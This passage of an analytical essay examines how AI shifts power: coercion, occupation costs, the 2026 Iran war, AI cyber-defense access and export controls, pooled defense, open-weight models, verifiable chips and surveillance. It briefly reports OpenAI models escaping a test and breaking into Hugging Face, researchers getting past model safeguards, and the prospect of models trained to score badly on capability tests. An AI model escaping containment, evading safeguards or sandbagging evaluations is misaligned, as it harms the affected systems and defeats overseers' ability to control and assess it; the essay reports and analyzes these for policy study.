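- The United States demanded the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962.
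- The Soviet Union demanded that China return to border talks in 1969, and succeeded on its second attempt.

They argue that a large nuclear advantage should matter most when the threat comes as a surprise. If a government knows about its opponent's weapons and enters a crisis anyway, it has already decided that the issue is worth the risk. Japan couldn't make that calculation because it didn't know the atomic bomb existed. An AI leader that revealed an unexpected capability might likewise have more leverage than one whose rivals had prepared for years. But Japan was already close to defeat, and the Soviet Union declared war on it two days after Hiroshima, so the bomb was not the only pressure on its government.

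The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to count successes per threat or per opportunity, and whether an arsenal influences a crisis when nobody mentions it. This matters for AI because silent concessions could be more common with AI than with nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser doubt that nuclear weapons have produced many, since nobody expects a nuclear attack over a minor issue and a major concession would be hard to hide. But a leader that could easily disrupt a country's ports or banks could credibly threaten to do so over minor issues, and might win many small concessions without making a public threat.

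### What happens after conquest

If threats fail, a leader can try to take over. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 reached Baghdad in about three weeks, but American troops stayed for more than eight years. In Afghanistan, the United States helped drive the Taliban from power in 2001 and fought them for almost 20 years, but they retook the country as American troops left. Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not what kept the United States from establishing the governments it wanted in either country.

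Conquest also reverses the roles of attacker and defender. The occupier has to guard pipelines, police stations, roads and officials, while insurgents choose where and when to strike. Guarding 1,000 sites with ten people each takes 10,000 guards, but an insurgent group might need only a dozen people to attack one site. Insurgents can win without defeating the occupier's army if they keep *c* high until the occupier decides that staying isn't worth it.

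Technology that makes conquest easy can also make occupation difficult if both sides can get it. Cheap attack drones might help an army break through a front, then help insurgents kill the officials the army appoints. A leader could avoid this problem only by keeping such weapons from the people it had conquered.

Occupation sometimes succeeds. During the Second World War, Germany governed occupied France with relatively few of its own officials, because French police and civil servants kept working, and it forced France to make very large payments. An occupier can profit for as long as it takes in more each year than it spends on control. Germany's methods were brutal, though, and the occupation ended because the Allies invaded, not because it cost too much to run.

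### The 2026 war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is a recent test of what AI-aided attack can achieve politically. American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other senior figures.

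Al-Shalchi (2026), in *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*, reports that five weeks of bombing destroyed Iran's air force, its air defenses and nearly all of its navy except small speedboats. The attackers beat Iran's defenses by any ordinary standard, but they were much less successful at getting what they wanted.

| Aim | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's air force and navy | Largely achieved |
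| Destroy its missiles | Partly achieved. Iran can still strike back. |
| Make sure it never gets a nuclear weapon | Unresolved |
| Bring down its government | Not achieved |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz to shipping | Not achieved |

About a month into the war, American sources estimated that a third of Iran's missiles and drones were gone and another third were probably damaged, destroyed or buried (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). But Khamenei's son replaced him, and the government took a harder line instead of collapsing.

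The nuclear aim shows why cooperation matters. Attackers can bomb a plant they know about, but they need Iran to let inspectors in to be sure there are no others. Bombing in June 2025 had already destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, but inspectors have not been able to return to the bombed sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't know the exact location of another plant, at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency had planned to inspect that plant on the day the 2025 bombing began. The United States and three European governments have since accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

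The war also created a new problem for the United States. Iran had lost its navy, but it could still threaten oil tankers. By August, reopening the Strait of Hormuz had become a central American aim, according to AP's *Iran war enters sixth month as Donald Trump's goals keep shifting* (2026). The two governments signed a memorandum in June that was meant to lead to peace, but the talks broke down and President Trump announced a "crushing economic operation" in August, as ABC News' *Tanker attacked in Strait of Hormuz, UKMTO says* (2026) reports. In early December, attacks reportedly hit five more tankers while diplomats met in Doha, according to Nicastro's *Iran War Day 282* (2026).

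Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the American commander had reportedly warned that the target list was mostly exhausted. Finding targets faster doesn't help once few are left worth hitting. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) treats the war as another failure of strategic bombing, which AI did not prevent.

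Others disagree about who is winning. Shuker and Milburn wrote in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (July 2026) that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. That looks too strong now, since Iran is under an American naval blockade that might yet force concessions, and the CIA's director says Iran will run out of oil revenue by the end of the year. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* (2026) agrees that a final victory is unattainable, but argues that the United States and its allies have made real gains and can keep Iran weaker than before.

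The war is a good test of whether destroying an opponent's conventional defenses makes it obey. It shows little about what a leader with a decisive advantage could do, because Iran kept enough missiles and drones to hurt its enemies. The United States also did not try to govern Iran, so the war provides no evidence about what controlling a country would require.

### Could AI do the governing?

The most serious objection to this historical evidence is that past occupiers relied on people to keep control. AI might replace the soldiers, police officers and clerks an occupier needs, and reduce *c* enough to make conquest worthwhile.

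Military planners have often used a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a country of 90 million people, about the size of Iran, that is 1.8 million, which is more than the entire active-duty American military. At $100,000 each, they would cost $180 billion a year. If machines did nine-tenths of the work at a tenth of the price, the annual cost would fall to about $34 billion. If the leader's demand were worth $500 billion and the war cost $100 billion, the leader could keep its forces there for almost 12 years before losing money, instead of a little over two.

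Machines would also change the politics of occupation. Voters might tolerate a long occupation if none of their own soldiers were dying. Automated forces would not refuse orders the way human soldiers sometimes do. In February 1979, Iran's army declared itself neutral in the revolution, and the shah's government fell the same day. AI could collect taxes, issue permits and answer complaints in the local language, so an occupier would depend less on local officials than Germany did in France.

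Weisiger expects AI to make governing harder instead. People who suspect that a message is AI propaganda may reject it even if it is true, and become more hostile to the occupier. This is a plausible objection to the claim that AI could persuade people to accept foreign rule, but not to the claim that AI could control people who never accept it. Afghanistan and Iraq are limited evidence about such control too, because both occupations relied on expensive foreign soldiers and on local forces that often had little loyalty to the government.

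Even if the machines worked well, they would cost money to build, power and repair, and insurgents could attack them. If a $500 drone can disable a $50,000 police robot, the insurgents can miss many times and still spend less than the robot cost.

Mistakes would also make it harder for a leader to impose control. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up such errors if nobody checks the results afterward. An automated police force that made such mistakes every week would give people new reasons to resist, and checking its decisions would require some of the staff that automation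 was supposed to replace.

Resentment could also make the occupation longer. If AI cuts the yearly cost of control by 90 percent but the occupier has to stay ten times as long, the total cost, *c* × *T*, stays the same.

A machine that never refuses orders will obey whoever controls it. The leader would have to protect its automated forces from hackers and from its own officers, since one person with the right access might turn an army against it. Other countries would also react to the conquest, for example by cutting off trade or arming themselves, and automation inside the occupied country would not reduce the resulting harm to the leader.

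How much cooperation the leader needs depends on what it wants. If it has conquered a country for its chip industry, it needs engineers who work carefully, and a robot guard can keep them at their desks more easily than it can make them solve problems. If it wants minerals or land, and has machines to do the digging, it hardly needs the inhabitants. Control would then be easiest, but the leader would have less reason to treat them well or even keep them alive.

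## Does AI-era defense favor a few large protectors?

Defense favors a few large protectors when it depends on the newest AI, and much less when older or open models are good enough. In the first case, a company or state that leads in AI but finds conquest too expensive could gain power by protecting others and threatening to stop. Nearly everyone might then be well defended, but power would be concentrated in the few protectors whose AI systems the rest relied on.

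### Why a big protector is cheaper

Suppose a first-rate AI defense service costs $100 million a year to run, however many clients it has. This pays for access to the best models, a research team and information about attacks. Each client adds another $5,000 for installation and support. With *n* clients, the average cost per client is

$100 million / *n* + $5,000

| Clients | Average cost per client |
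|---|---|
| 100 | $1,005,000 |
| 1,000 | $105,000 |
| 10,000 | $15,000 |
| 100,000 | $6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $5,100 |

A provider with 10,000 clients can't match the price of one with 100,000, but growing from 100,000 clients to a million saves only $900 more per client. A market of a million clients can support ten providers charging about $6,000 each, and many clients would pay 18 percent more than a single provider would charge in order to have a choice. If the fixed cost were $1 billion, ten equal providers would each have to charge $15,000, while a single provider could charge $6,000.

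Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the fixed cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A security company can avoid that cost by renting a model from a developer, which spreads the cost over all its customers, but the company then depends on that developer.

Large providers also learn about new attack methods sooner. If attackers choose companies at random, a provider with half the market sees a new method after two attacks on average, and one with 5 percent sees it after 20. The large provider can then warn its other clients. Small providers can close much of this gap by sharing what they see.

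A lack of early access to the best models is harder to make up for. A provider that gets a new model six months before its competitors can find flaws that they miss, no matter how many clients they have.

### Protection as a business

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. When clients of two agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight. If one agency keeps winning, the other's clients switch to it. If the two are evenly matched, they eventually agree to obey a common court. Nozick concluded that each territory would end up with one dominant protective association, or a federation that works like one. This association would become a minimal state once it stopped non-clients in its territory from enforcing their own rights and protected them in return.

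Nozick's argument assumes that protection is relative, so the second-best agency is worth little to a client whose opponent has hired the best one. AI defense would work this way if security depended on the ratio of capabilities between the two sides. If it only requires reaching a certain level of capability, the second-best provider may be good enough, and many providers can survive. Security companies also don't normally attack one another's clients. Nozick's theory fits governments better, because they might use the same models to protect their allies' networks and break into their rivals'.

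In *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence* (1958), the historian Frederic Lane treated governments as businesses that sell protection. He thought protection on land was a natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can provide it more cheaply than several. A monopolist can charge more than the protection costs, and Lane called this surplus "tribute".

Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that a ruler who charges people for protection against a threat he created is running a racket. An AI company that sells defenses against models like its own could face the same accusation. The accusation is weaker if competitors would soon have built such models anyway. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

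Mancur Olson explained why a protector might still treat people fairly well. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he compared a roving bandit, who steals everything and leaves, with a stationary one, who takes a share every year. The stationary bandit protects his victims from other bandits and leaves them enough to keep producing, because he wants to tax them again. But if he expects to lose control soon, he has a reason to take everything now. An AI leader with a short lead might be tempted to do the same.

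### When protection becomes leverage

A protector can demand more from a client that would lose more by leaving. Suppose a bank's next-best provider charges the same price but would let through attacks costing the bank an extra $3 million a year, and switching would cost a one-time $2 million. Leaving would cost the bank $5 million in the first year, so its current provider could demand almost that much extra. If the bank already had the other provider's system installed and tested, the limit would fall to $3 million. If that system also stopped the same attacks, the current provider would have almost no leverage.

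Switching also takes time. A bank that needs six months to replace its provider can't do much about a cutoff that takes effect tonight.

The provider may want something other than money, especially if it is a government. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a partnership that gives it access to American AI technology.

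### Organizations that can't defend themselves

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

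Spending so little may have made sense for these companies. Skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets, and much of the harm from a breach falls on customers whose data leaks. AI makes small targets worth attacking by reducing the human work an attack requires. The paper also argues that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because AI will let attackers produce exploits sooner.

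These organizations look like natural clients for a large protector, which could monitor thousands of them at a price none could match alone. But companies that don't expect an attack may not buy protection, and the paper reports that they tend to increase spending sharply only after an attack succeeds. A wave of attacks might therefore bring in many new clients at once, when they have little power to bargain. Some would still be exposed, because an outside provider can't easily fix old software that a client won't replace.

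### Who gets the strongest defensive tools

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let chosen organizations repair software with Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much one company can decide. The eleven launch partners in April 2026 were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

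In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It looked for organizations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access.

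Choosing widely used software makes sense, since one repair protects every user. But it also gave a head start to large companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security to others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI was also vetting applicants for a less restricted version of GPT-5.5.

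Access has since become much wider. In August, Anthropic began offering business customers scans by the newer Mythos 5. Customers see the flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains. In October, the company opened three tiers of direct access to Mythos models and moved Glasswing members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

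| Tier | Intended users | Maximum users per organization | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, individual researchers | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Teams that test defenses by attacking them | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Teams authorized to test critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None. Anthropic reviews applications with the US government. |

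Within six months, Anthropic went from inviting about 50 organizations to letting individuals apply. This is evidence against the fear that a developer would keep its best defensive tools for a small group. But Anthropic still decides who may use them to protect others. A security company needs separate approval for each service or product it offers clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers instruct the model freely. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

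The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access to AI concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies and distracts from basic security. It points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, by $700 million. The essay accepts that a temporary restriction, which is roughly what happened with defensive uses, may have been right for Mythos.

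### The June 2026 directive

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could overrule a protector. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that led it to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards for the general public. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. Its license requirement exempted neither allies nor Anthropic's own foreign employees.

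The directive is no longer in force. On June 26, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

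The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the directive. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the directive took a tool away from defenders without denying attackers much. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Commerce had previously told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

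The US government gained influence over AI companies from the dispute. Anthropic promised it expanded early access to future frontier models and their safeguards. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the government's "voluntary" reviews of new models as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A foreign hospital that relies on an American AI company for its defense therefore also relies on the American government.

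Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and the possibility alone helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo. Building an independent alternative to frontier AI would be harder. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

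### How clients could stay independent

Competition limits what any one company can demand, but it offers less protection against a government with authority over several competitors. A client could switch from Anthropic to OpenAI if Anthropic raised its prices, but both companies are subject to American export law. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend having at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that customers in Europe and Asia are already looking for less erratic suppliers. If that continues, the United States could weaken its leverage over foreign customers by using it. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

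A client that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer or its government decides. Open models also make it easier for small protectors to compete. If a free model cut the fixed cost in the earlier example from $100 million to $5 million, a provider would need 5,000 clients instead of 100,000 to reach an average cost of $6,000 per client.

But the client needs hardware as well as the model. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a small country could spend tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to build enough domestic capacity for its government and critical infrastructure. They advise storing the models locally, since a government could also block the websites that distribute them. In July 2026, the American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese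 open-weight models.

The fallback would still be weaker than the best closed models. It could handle much routine work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, but it might miss flaws that the newest models can find.

Some defenses keep working after the protector leaves. A patch that Mythos helped write still works after Anthropic cuts off access to the model. Programmers can also use AI to rewrite old software in languages that prevent whole classes of memory errors. A client that expects to lose access to the best model should therefore use its time with it to make lasting repairs.

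These repairs don't cover new code. Suppose a protector's model removes every flaw from a program before access ends, and each later update adds 20 new ones. After five updates the program has 100 flaws if nobody searches for them, but 10 if the client's own open model finds 90% of them. Someone also has to watch the network for intruders every day, so a client that outsources this work needs a replacement ready before any cutoff.

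## Can many weaker actors defend themselves together?

Many weaker actors can defend themselves together when their efforts add up, for example when allies divide the search for software flaws. Joining forces helps much less when an attacker can get in through the weakest ally, or when the defense requires the best AI.

### How efforts combine

Economists used to assume that a group's protection depends on the sum of what its members contribute. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that it can also depend on the smallest or largest contribution. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied this to computer security and illustrated it with a city wall. If everyone piles stones on the same wall, the total matters. If the wall's height varies, attackers climb the lowest part. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters.

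Interceptor drones are an example of defense by sum. If ten allies each build 1,000 and can send them wherever an attack comes, they have 10,000 drones to meet it.

The security of a shared intelligence network depends on its weakest member, because an attacker who breaks into one government can read what the others have shared. If each of ten governments has a 5 percent chance of a break-in each year, and break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one break-in a year is 40 percent. With 30 governments, it is 79 percent.

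Whether defenders find a well-hidden flaw depends on the best effort any one of them makes. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the SQLite database program that only attackers had known about. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the flaw was patched before anyone exploited it. One capable searcher was enough to protect every user who installed the patch.

The temptation to free ride, or let others pay, also differs. Varian's model gives these results:

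| Protection depends on | Who determines how much protection there is | Temptation to free ride |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of efforts | The member that gains most per dollar it spends | Strong |
| The weakest member | The member that gains least per dollar it spends | Weak |
| The best effort | The member that gains most per dollar it spends | Strong |

A member of a shared network gains little by neglecting its own security, because everyone's protection, including its own, then falls to that level. Hirshleifer found that groups fall furthest short of the protection they need when it depends on whichever member makes the greatest effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments and found strong support for it.

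But a poor member may be unable to do more to protect itself, even if it wants to. Its richer allies may then gain more by paying for that member's security than by improving their own.

### Ten defenders and 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the leader's AI has found all of them. Ten defenders use the program, and each has enough AI to find ten flaws. If they search at random, each defender has a 90 percent chance of missing any given flaw, and there is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten miss it.

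| How the ten defenders search | Flaws each can fix | Flaws the leader can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, without sharing | 10 | 90 |
| All search the whole program, then share | 65 | 35 |
| Each searches a different tenth, then they share | 100 | 0 |

The defenders do the same amount of work in every row. If they did not divide the program among themselves, they would need 22 members to find 90 percent of the flaws and 44 to find 99 percent.

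Dividing the search matters even more if the defenders all use the same AI model. If they don't divide it, in the worst case all ten would find the same ten flaws and gain nothing by sharing them.

The last row assumes that a defender can find every flaw in its part of the program. If only the newest models can detect some of the flaws, the group needs a member with one of those models, and recruiting more members with older models won't help find them. Each member also has to install the patches, so a careless one can remain exposed even if the group finds every flaw.

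### What keeps defenders from pooling

Suppose the joint search costs $10 million and protects each of the ten countries from $3 million in damage. The search is worth $30 million to the group, but no country would pay for it alone. If one larger country stood to lose $12 million, it would pay the whole cost, and the others could benefit without paying. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used similar reasoning in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) to explain why NATO's large members carried a disproportionate share of the burden. Smaller countries may welcome this arrangement, but it leaves them dependent on one protector.

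Distrust is another obstacle. A government that finds a security flaw may keep it secret and use it for spying. Governments may also suspect that an ally's security tools contain a backdoor. *Part III* of a series on secure AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

A thief could also steal a shared list of unfixed flaws from any of the ten members. The list would hardly help a leader that had already found every flaw, but it could show a criminal group dozens it didn't know about. Pooling could therefore make the members safer from the leader while exposing them to weaker attackers until they install the fixes. They can reduce this risk by reporting each flaw directly to the software's maker instead of circulating a list.

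Security fixes can themselves reveal flaws to attackers if they are published before users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions tested, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The whole project cost more than $100,000, and similar attacks on Google Chrome failed. The researchers advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is harder for open-source projects because their contributors work in public.

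A leader can also break up a group by bargaining with its members one at a time. Suppose pooled defense is worth $10 million a year to each of ten countries but needs at least eight of them to work. The leader offers three countries access to its own AI, worth $12 million each, if they quit. The pool no longer works without them, so the other seven might accept access worth only $2 million each. In total, the leader has provided access worth $50 million to end an arrangement worth $100 million to its members.

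American policy has already favored some followers over others. A January 2025 rule gave 18 close allies preferential access to AI technology and capped how much computing power most other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main requirements took effect. When the United States cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, it restored access for selected partners first. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent countries to seek, in coalitions where possible, standing guarantees that include published criteria for restrictions and advance consultation. A coalition would have more to offer in return, but only if its members refused separate deals.

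### Alliances and open-source software

NATO has treated cyber defense as part of its collective defense since 2014, so a serious enough cyberattack on one member could bring a response from all of them. But each member still protects its own networks. In 2022, Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's government services. Albania considered asking for a collective response but cut diplomatic ties with Iran instead, and American specialists came to search its networks for intruders. The whole alliance's strength backs the threat of a joint response, but this practical help came from its strongest member.

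Open-source software shows both the value of pooling resources and the harm from free riding. Much of the web relied on the encryption software OpenSSL in 2014, when researchers discovered a serious flaw in it called Heartbleed. The project had one full-time developer and was getting about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, a dozen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to support important open-source projects. They could have afforded this earlier, but each could use OpenSSL without paying.

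Governments can get around free riding by paying for tools and giving them away. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest, ending in August 2025, to build AI systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source. A country that contributed nothing can use them, but it still needs computers to run them and people to check the patches.

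### Sharing computing power

A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Ten countries could buy one together for $300 million to $500 million each. If a model needs 64 chips, the cluster could run about 1,500 copies of it at once, giving the countries a lot of capacity to search software for flaws.

The European Union has the largest plan of this kind. Its InvestAI program aims to raise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have at most 500,000 chips, fewer than the 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single cluster owned by the American company SpaceXAI. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States. The plan is therefore much better suited to running good models for defense than to overtaking the leaders.

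In another arrangement, the United Arab Emirates financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski see such projects as a workable middle path for countries that can't afford enough capacity alone. But the EU also has to import its chips. A shared data center could keep running if the United States stopped selling chips, but its owners would have trouble expanding it or replacing failed hardware.

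### Open-weight models as a common resource

Countries with enough computing power can already benefit from someone else's training by downloading open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the best closed models' scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

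The lag was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, but it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The lag also depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, at its launch in October, scored above Fable 5.1 and second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on another Artificial Analysis index. Both comparisons leave out models that the leading companies haven't released.

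Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters more for finding flaws, and it seems to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after that estimate, so the gap may have narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for models tested in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

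Open models are also cheap to run. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open model with similar hacking ability, on tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, so a group of defenders could afford about two and a half times as many searches with the open model.

Defenders have used open-weight models in a real emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Critic Henry Papadatos replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals, so its success is weak evidence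 that they could do the same.

Attackers can use open-weight models too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but AISI also warns that users can remove safeguards from open models. An open-weight release therefore helps followers against the leader most if they use it to fix their systems before criminals use it to attack them.

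The supply of open models is a best-effort problem, because a few developers pay for the training and everybody else downloads the result. Followers therefore have little control over whether the next model will be open. For example, China could stop its companies from releasing their best models, and the copies that followers already had would then fall further behind each month.

### Chips that could keep AI powers in balance

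Followers could also ask the leaders to accept limits that others can check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the checks into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could monitor all the data entering and leaving the chip. The processor could certify, for example, that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing how the model works. It could also block forbidden computations. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign the certificates.

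Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to use these devices to keep one country from getting too far ahead.

| Arrangement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Limit the computing used to train each model | Better algorithms get more from the same computing |
| Limit models' scores on capability tests | Developers could train models to do badly on purpose |
| Share the leading models with other countries | Chips can't easily enforce this without a trusted third party |
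| Let each group of countries block the others' AI computing | Blocking only dangerous projects is much harder than blocking everything |
| Develop all frontier AI in one joint project | Rival governments would have to agree to it |

Sharing models would help followers most directly. The leader's model could run privately on a follower's own chips, while the device kept the follower from copying the model or removing its safeguards. The leader could not withdraw the model, so the follower would no longer have to fear a sudden cutoff, but it would need a new agreement to get the next model.

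The leader would have to give up much of its advantage, so Aarne and Petrie expect it to prefer a narrower promise not to threaten other countries' sovereignty. For example, it might agree not to build missile defenses that could defeat those countries' nuclear deterrents. They think followers may reject this promise, because by the time the leader invents an unforeseen weapon, the followers could be too weak to bargain. Followers have more leverage now, because no country makes frontier chips entirely by itself. Those that supply essential parts or machines could demand such guarantees in return.

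The devices don't exist yet in a form that rival governments could trust. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say that several technical problems remain. One is that inspections could miss small-scale sabotage. If inspectors took apart one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips, but only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single sabotaged chip, which might be enough to steal a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a country could secretly get around the rules on a large number of chips and then veto any changes to those rules, gaining an advantage over every country that still obeyed them.

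## Does AI help states watch citizens more than it helps citizens hide?

So far, AI has helped states watch citizens more than it has helped citizens hide. Watching everyone used to take too much work for a state, and AI can now do that work at low cost. Meanwhile, most of a citizen's defenses have to keep working against surveillance tools that keep improving. Strong encryption is the main exception, but a state can often get around it by seizing a phone or ordering a company to cooperate.

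Here the state is the attacker, and citizens defend their privacy. The state succeeds when it learns something a citizen wants to hide, such as who wrote a post or attended a protest. Calling the state the attacker isn't a moral judgment, since police also use surveillance to catch murderers.

### The work that AI takes over

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees in 1989, or one for every 180 people, and even more informants. It needed so many because people had to do nearly every step of surveillance.

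| Step | What limited it before AI | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Officers had to follow people or tap phones one at a time | Little, because phones, cameras and payment systems already record most people |
| Identify | Someone had to recognize a face or a writing style | Software can compare one face or text with millions |
| Link | Clerks had to match files from different agencies | Software can match records even when names are missing |
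| Interpret | Analysts had to listen and read | Language models can read everything and flag what matters |
| Act | Officers had to infiltrate groups, question people and arrest them | AI can pose as a group member, but arrests still take officers |

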